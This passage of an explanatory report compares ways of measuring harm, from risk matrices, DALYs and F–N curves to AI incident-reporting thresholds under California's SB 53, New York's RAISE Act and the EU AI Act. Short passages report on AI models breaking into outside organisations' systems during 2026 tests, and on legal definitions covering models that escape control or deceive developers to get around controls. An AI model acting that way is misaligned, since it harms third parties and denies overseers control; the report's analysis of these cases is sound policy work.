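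The reports described realised severity, while the teams were probably imagining the worst likely result, which is closer to potential severity, so that gap doesn't prove that the teams exaggerated. The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the people who reported incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. With so few reports and no count of unreported mistakes, nobody can tell which group was nearer the truth. The missed doses are clearer evidence that a team should read the incident records before scoring.

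None of these studies tested whether organisations that use matrices have fewer accidents. Cox noted in 2008 that there was little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

### Putting different harms on one scale

An explosion can injure people, destroy equipment and ruin a company's reputation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows for all these kinds of loss on a matrix and mentions money as a possible common scale. Without such a scale, planners can't add harms together. They also can't use a matrix to work out how many cuts matter as much as one burn, because no particular number of low risks on a matrix equals a medium one, according to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote.

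Health researchers measure harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A death counts as the number of years the person would otherwise have lived. An injury counts as the number of years it lasts, multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death).

If the laboratory's fatal fire kills one person with 50 years left to live, it causes a loss of 50 DALYs. A burn with a weight of 0.3 that lasts a tenth of a year causes a loss of 0.03, and a cut with a weight of 0.005 that lasts a week causes a loss of about 0.0001. At the laboratory's rates, fires account for 0.25 DALYs a year, cuts for 0.01 and burns for 0.006. But if each burn also left a scar with a weight of 0.05 for the next 50 years, burns would account for about 0.5 DALYs a year, twice as many as fires.

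People argue about disability weights. The Global Burden of Disease study, their main source, first based them on the judgments of health professionals and later on surveys of the public. People who live with a disability often rate their lives more highly than outsiders do, so the weights depend on whom researchers ask. Critics object that a death at 80 counts for much less than a death at 20. Early versions of the study also gave less weight to years lived in childhood and old age, a practice its researchers dropped in 2010.

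Analysts can use money to measure broken equipment and fraud as well as injuries. To put a value on deaths, economists study what people pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, together they accept $10 million for one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023, more than twice the $6 million that Wheatley and colleagues used for nuclear accidents.

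The main objection to valuing deaths by the money people accept for taking risks is that poorer people accept less for the same risk, often because they have few other choices. Taken literally, the method would make their deaths count for less, so governments usually apply one figure to everyone in a country. Multiplying that figure by the number of deaths also treats one accident that kills 100 people as equal to 100 accidents that kill one each. Some legal limits on catastrophe do not treat them as equal. Harms such as a wrongful arrest or a fake sexual image are harder to price than deaths because nobody willingly accepts them for money.

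### How aviation classes events

Airlines receive many reports of events that hurt nobody, and they have to decide which to investigate first. Around 2010, ARMS, a group of aviation safety specialists, published a method for this called event risk classification. For each report, a safety officer judges what accident the event could most credibly have led to and how effective the remaining safeguards against that accident were. The officer then uses these two judgments to look up a number in a grid.

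| Most credible accident | Effective safeguards left | Limited | Minimal | None effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |

An event that could not have led to an accident scores 1. Suppose two airliners are on course to collide, every warning fails, and one pilot happens to look up and turn away. Nobody is hurt, but the event scores 500 because only minimal protection remained. An event in which a passenger sprains an ankle on the steps scores 100. An airline that ranked the two events by realised severity would investigate the sprained ankle first.

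The method resembles precursor analysis at nuclear plants, but it relies on an officer's judgment instead of a computer model. The numbers in each row are about five times those in the row below, so, unlike those in an ordinary matrix, they represent rough relative risks and an airline can add them up across events. As with any count of near misses, the total depends on how many events staff report, and officers may disagree about whether a pilot's glance counts as a safeguard.

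The European Union has adopted a related scheme, which national aviation authorities have had to use since 2023.

### Ranking AI harms by severity ratings

AI incident records rarely give a loss in money or years of life, so some researchers have tried to rank AI harms from ordinal ratings alone. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) proposed an index, AIH, that rises as a larger share of a category's incidents fall at high severity levels. AIH is defined as the area under a curve, which equals the average severity rank of the incidents minus one half, all divided by the number of levels.

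The researchers tested the AIH score on 816 expert annotations from AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents. In this test, severity depended on who was harmed, not how badly. They ranked nine groups from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9), and stressed that this order was only illustrative. Political and economic harm came first with an AIH of 0.85, equivalent to an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9. Reordering the groups could have given this category any score from 0.13 to 0.86 with the same annotations.

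Vei and colleagues found that the ranking of harms barely changed when they swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, so the method can tolerate small disagreements. A much larger change, such as treating harm to vulnerable people as the worst kind and harm to the general public as the mildest, could produce a very different list.

Giudici and colleagues applied AIH to MIT's ratings of how severe each harm was in 1,498 incidents. They also calculated the relative distance-Gini, an index from a branch of statistics that economists use to study inequality. The table shows four of the ten types of harm. The average ratings can be calculated from the AIH scores.

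| Type of harm | AIH for direct harm | Average rating (0–5) | Distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.36 (1st) | 1.65 | 0.36 (10th) |
| Financial | 0.31 (4th) | 1.34 | 0.39 (6th) |
| Physical | 0.27 (7th) | 1.14 | 0.44 (4th) |
| Environmental | 0.25 (10th) | 1.00 | 0.46 (1st) |

Malicious content ranks first on AIH and last on the distance-Gini because its ratings are spread relatively widely across the levels from 1 to 5. AIH increases with the average rating, which this spread raises. The distance-Gini measures how unevenly incidents are distributed across the levels, counted separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so the wide spread lowers it.

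Nearly all the environmental ratings are at level 1, so environmental harm gets a distance-Gini of 0.4612, almost the same as the 0.4619 it would get if all of them were. The score would also be 0.4619 if every rating were at level 5, because the formula does not account for which level the incidents are at.

Giudici and colleagues warn that high values on the second index "do not by themselves indicate greater absolute severity" and do not show that a harm is more common or affects more people. They still suggest that the index may help identify harms that deserve a closer look. For environmental harm, a high score mostly means that the database contains almost no serious cases, which is a weak reason to prioritize that harm.

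AIH is the better guide to severity, but averaging ranks assumes that the levels are equally far apart, an assumption AIH was designed to avoid. A category whose incidents are all at level 2 averages 2. A category with four-fifths of its incidents at level 1 and the rest at level 5 averages only 1.8, even though it may include thousands of deaths. Physical harm, which includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, ranks seventh of the ten types for direct harm.

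Both indices also leave out how often harm happens per use of AI. Neither uses the fields in MIT's data for the number of people affected. Where those fields are complete, they would be a better starting point for estimating total harm than another way of averaging the ratings.

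## Limits and thresholds for rare catastrophes

An average can hide the risk of a catastrophe, as it does in MIT's ratings for physical harm. Some regulators therefore judge catastrophes separately, by limiting how often an accident of a given size may happen. A site that exceeds the limit has to make changes even if its expected loss is low.

These limits are used alongside limits on individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person near a site will die in an accident there. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009), a review of European practice, found that countries had largely agreed this chance should be below about one in a million for the general public. But individual risk does not depend on how many people are exposed. A plant beside a farmhouse and a plant beside a stadium could give each neighbour the same chance of dying, though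 only the plant beside the stadium could kill thousands. Engineers call the probability of an accident with many deaths societal risk and usually show it on an F–N curve, as TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains.

### Drawing an F–N curve

An F–N curve shows the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency of accidents at least this deadly |
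|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 1 | 0.005 (once in 200 years) | 0.00552 |
| Fire | 10 | 0.0005 (once in 2,000 years) | 0.00052 |
| Toxic cloud | 100 | 0.00002 (once in 50,000 years) | 0.00002 |

The last column is a running total of the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident in the bottom row and working up. The graph shows deaths on the horizontal axis and these totals on the vertical axis. Both axes normally use logarithmic scales, on which each main mark is ten times the one before.

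The resulting graph descends in steps from left to right. Its height is 0.00552 at one death, 0.00052 from two deaths to 10, and 0.00002 from 11 to 100. The height at 50 deaths is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least 50 people, which is 0.00002, or once in 50,000 years on average. The site's expected loss is 0.012 deaths a year, and the toxic cloud accounts for a sixth of it.

### British and Dutch limits

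In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts commonly extend this point into a line, F = 0.01/N, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The Dutch guideline for each installation is F = 0.001/N², for accidents with at least 10 deaths. Dutch planners developed it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to other sites with large amounts of dangerous substances.

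| Deaths | British limit | Dutch guideline | Invented site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years | once in about 1,900 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years | once in 50,000 years |

The invented site is within the British limit at both sizes, but its risk is 52 times the Dutch guideline at 10 deaths and 200 times at 100. However, a British operator below the limit must still reduce the risk further where that is reasonable, while Dutch authorities can allow a site to exceed the guideline if they justify the decision.

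On logarithmic scales, both formulas give straight lines. The British line has a slope of −1, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Frequency multiplied by deaths is 0.01 everywhere on the line. The Dutch line has a slope of −2, so the larger accident must be a hundred times rarer. A slope steeper than −1 gives a death in a large accident more weight than a death in a small one.

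The extra weight that the Dutch guideline gives to large accidents can favour the site with more expected deaths. Suppose one site's only possible accident would kill 10 people once in 110,000 years, and another's would kill 100 people once in 5 million years. The first site meets the guideline and the second exceeds it, although the second has less than a quarter of the first's expected deaths.

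Limits for single sites also give little indication of the total risk across a country. If 1,000 sites each had an accident with 100 deaths as often as the British line allows, the country would average one every ten years. An operator could also increase its total allowed risk by dividing one plant into several. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that F–N limits can lead to inconsistent decisions for reasons like these. They preferred to include any extra weight for large accidents in the calculation of expected harm.

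### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal explained the test in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when an unsupported part of a tunnel wall collapsed. An employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave the risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

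The Health and Safety Executive combines this test with limits on individual risk. It normally treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the benefits. Below about one in a million, it does not usually press for more precautions. Between these levels, it tolerates the risk only if the employer has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

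Suppose a wall around the invented site's tanks would last 25 years and prevent the toxic cloud. The cloud causes an expected 0.002 deaths a year, so the wall would prevent an expected 0.05 deaths over its life. If planners value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £100,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a £150,000 wall, but the operator would probably have to build it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. The operator could refuse to build a £5 million wall, which would cost 50 times the benefit. The law does not fix a ratio, though British officials have suggested factors of up to about 10 for the more serious risks.

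Even with a factor of 10, the operator would not have to spend more than £1 million to prevent an accident that could kill 100 people. Anyone who finds that too little could argue that the cloud would occur more often than once in 50,000 years. At once in 5,000 years, the benefit would be £1 million before applying the factor. They could instead argue that 100 deaths at once are worse than 100 separate deaths.

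### The average loss in the worst cases

Banks and insurers often use conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, so that smaller, more common losses do not mask rare disasters. International banking rules, for example, use the worst 2.5 per cent.

Suppose a company loses £1 million in 95 per cent of years, £10 million in 4 per cent and £200 million in 1 per cent. Its average loss is £3.35 million a year. In the worst 5 per cent of years, its average loss is (4 × £10 million + 1 × £200 million) / 5, or £48 million. If the worst loss were £2 billion instead, this figure would rise to £408 million. A manager who looked only at the smallest loss that the company exceeds in no more than one year in twenty would see £1 million in both cases.

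The measure is less useful for accidents as rare as those at the chemical site. Fatal accidents there happen in about 0.6 per cent of years, so all of them fall within the worst 5 per cent. The average number of deaths in those worst years is 0.24, which is 20 times the expected deaths per year. Ranking similar sites by this figure would therefore give the same order as ranking them by expected deaths.

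When losses are heavy-tailed, the average loss beyond a threshold is also very sensitive to the tail index. For a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, the average loss beyond any high threshold is three times the threshold. At an index of 1.1, it is eleven times the threshold. Two analysts could therefore agree on how often losses exceed £10 million but estimate the average of those losses at £30 million and £110 million.

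### Should deaths in large accidents count for more?

Experiments give little support to the claim that the public is especially averse to disasters, which regulators often use to justify steep limits. In a 2010 study by Christoph Rheinberger, neither lay participants nor hazard experts gave extra weight to larger accidents when evaluating choices involving between 1 and 100 possible deaths. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found in 1995 that people would pay more to prevent a death on the London Underground than on the roads, mainly because passengers have less control underground rather than because an accident there could kill many people at once.

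Slovic and colleagues argued in 1984 that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how society reacts to an accident, because people also respond to what the accident suggests about the future. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time but changed the nuclear industry, while a train crash that kills dozens may have few lasting effects if everyone understands the cause. These findings fit the research on dread better than a formula based on the number of deaths. They are weaker evidence about disasters far larger than the ones people were asked about, such as the destruction of a city.

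Giving extra weight to deaths in disasters can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a government has £30 million to spend on safety, and preventing a death costs £1 million on the roads and £3 million at chemical plants. Spending everything on roads would prevent 30 deaths. If officials counted each death in a chemical disaster as five ordinary deaths, they would spend the money on the plants and prevent 10.

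Supporters of giving disasters extra weight can reply that a disaster does more harm than its death toll suggests. It may overwhelm hospitals, force thousands of people from their homes, or kill so many of a town's residents that the town never recovers. These are good reasons to spend more, but planners can add them directly to the expected loss. They would then have to estimate the size of each harm, which they don't have to do when they use a slope of −2.

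The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction rules out all future generations. People who accept this have a reason to treat extinction as a special case, but not to think that a death in an accident that kills 100 people matters more than a death in one that kills 10.

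### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If planners only multiply probability by harm, a large enough harm can dominate every decision, however unlikely it is. Weitzman's theorem about climate change is an extreme case. In "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the victim thinks the reward is, the stranger can promise one large enough that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet.

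One response, defended by the philosopher Bradley Monton, is to ignore probabilities below some very low cut-off. In safety planning, this would miss small risks that add up to a large one. If a government ignored any yearly risk below one in a million, then 1,000 companies could each create a 1 in 2 million yearly chance of the same catastrophe. The government would ignore every company, although together they would create a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,000.

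Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that the problem is hard to escape. In their example, a person starts with a certain good and is offered a series of gambles, each with 99 per cent of the previous chance of paying out but a prize ten times as good. Each trade looks worth making, but after 2,000 of them the person has exchanged a certain good for about a 1 in 540 million chance of winning anything. To avoid this, a person must either refuse a vastly better prize at some point because its chance is slightly lower, or accept that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

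The puzzle matters less for AI than people sometimes suppose, because the published estimates are not that small. Superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, far below the specialists' figure. With a world population of 8 billion, that still implies about 30 million expected deaths, or 390,000 a year from 2022 to 2100, about a third of the number who die on the roads each year. If the estimate is roughly right, the expected deaths alone justify a large effort to reduce the risk, provided that the effort would work. The serious doubt is whether anyone can estimate such a probability well.

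### Thresholds in Californian and New York law

AI laws also separate catastrophes from other harms, but they define them by severity and do not set an acceptable frequency. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

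- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The British limit for industrial sites also starts at about 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of once in 5,000 years. California sets no such frequency for a "material" risk. A numerical limit would be hard to enforce. By the rule of three, one developer would have to operate for 15,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that its risk was below the British limit.

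Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. For some incidents, the reporting threshold is lower than the threshold for catastrophic risk. A single injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a model. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, also counts only if someone is hurt. An incident that harms no one counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

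The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but normally gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe it has occurred. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

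Both laws would probably leave some useful precursors unreported. When Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026, nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it first disclosed. On those facts, none of the four would clearly have required a report.

### Thresholds in European law and the code of practice

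The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. For AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, a serious incident can be one death or serious harm to one person's health. It can also be serious harm to property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. Under the Act's *Article 73*, companies have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach.

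These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that the delay covers incident reporting.

The amendment did not delay the separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code covers incidents.

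| Rule | What developers must report | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | One death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days |
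| EU code of practice | The same kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days |

Under the European code, developers should report theft of a model's weights within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The code also covers serious cyberattacks to which a model contributed, so it would probably have applied to some of the 2026 break-ins if the models involved fell under it. Developers do not have to report each near miss, but they should include patterns of near misses in their reports on serious incidents and reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that a risk has become unacceptable.

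The code requires every developer to assess four risks when deciding whether to release a model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each developer divides each risk into tiers based on what a model can do, then explains which tiers are acceptable and why. The Commission sets no maximum probability and accepts a risk matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high", so two companies could follow the code and tolerate very different risks.

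### One company's threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a higher threshold than either state. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A disaster that killed 500 people could therefore meet California's definition of a catastrophe but not OpenAI's definition of severe harm. California's law now requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers risks at the state's threshold.

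OpenAI's version tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that could make existing routes to severe harm easier is rated "high" and needs safeguards before release. A model that could open up new routes is rated "critical" and also needs safeguards during development. This version no longer tracks persuasion, which OpenAI handles through its usage rules, whereas the European code treats large-scale manipulation as one of its four main risks.

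### Frequent harms below the thresholds

Most of the harms in the AI incident databases fall far below the American thresholds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a scam that took $25.6 million with the help of AI. That is about a fortieth of California's threshold, and people ran the scam, so it would not count as a model acting without oversight. A million separate frauds of $2,000 each would cost $2 billion, but they would not count either, because the threshold applies to single incidents.

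Other rules cover some of these harms:

- Fake sexual images. An EU ban on AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images or child abuse material applies from 2 December 2026, as the National Law Review reports. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including faked ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.
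- Other deepfakes. The EU has required labels on them since August 2026. New York has its own disclosure rules for synthetic media, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.
- Chatbots and suicide. A death to which a chatbot contributed would normally fall outside SB 53 but could require a report within 10 days under the European code. California passed a separate law on companion chatbots in 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services.
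- Biased decisions. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a reportable breach of fundamental rights. This duty begins only in December 2027, and a lender has to notice the bias before anyone can report it.

Fraud is illegal with or without AI, but police figures seldom show whether AI was involved. Incident reports and the databases both miss job losses and a gradual decline in trust. Of these rules, only California's chatbot law is likely to produce a regular count of common events, and it counts referrals rather than harms.

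A high threshold is reasonable for a compulsory report due within a few days, since officials could not investigate every scam. Safety-critical industries handle smaller events in other ways. Wei and Heim reviewed nine such industries and found that a reporting system is rarely good both for punishing companies and for learning from mistakes, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report. American aviation therefore supplements its compulsory reports with at least eight voluntary schemes for pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and others. A similar voluntary scheme for AI could collect reports of harmless break-ins and small frauds without lowering the legal threshold for a catastrophe.
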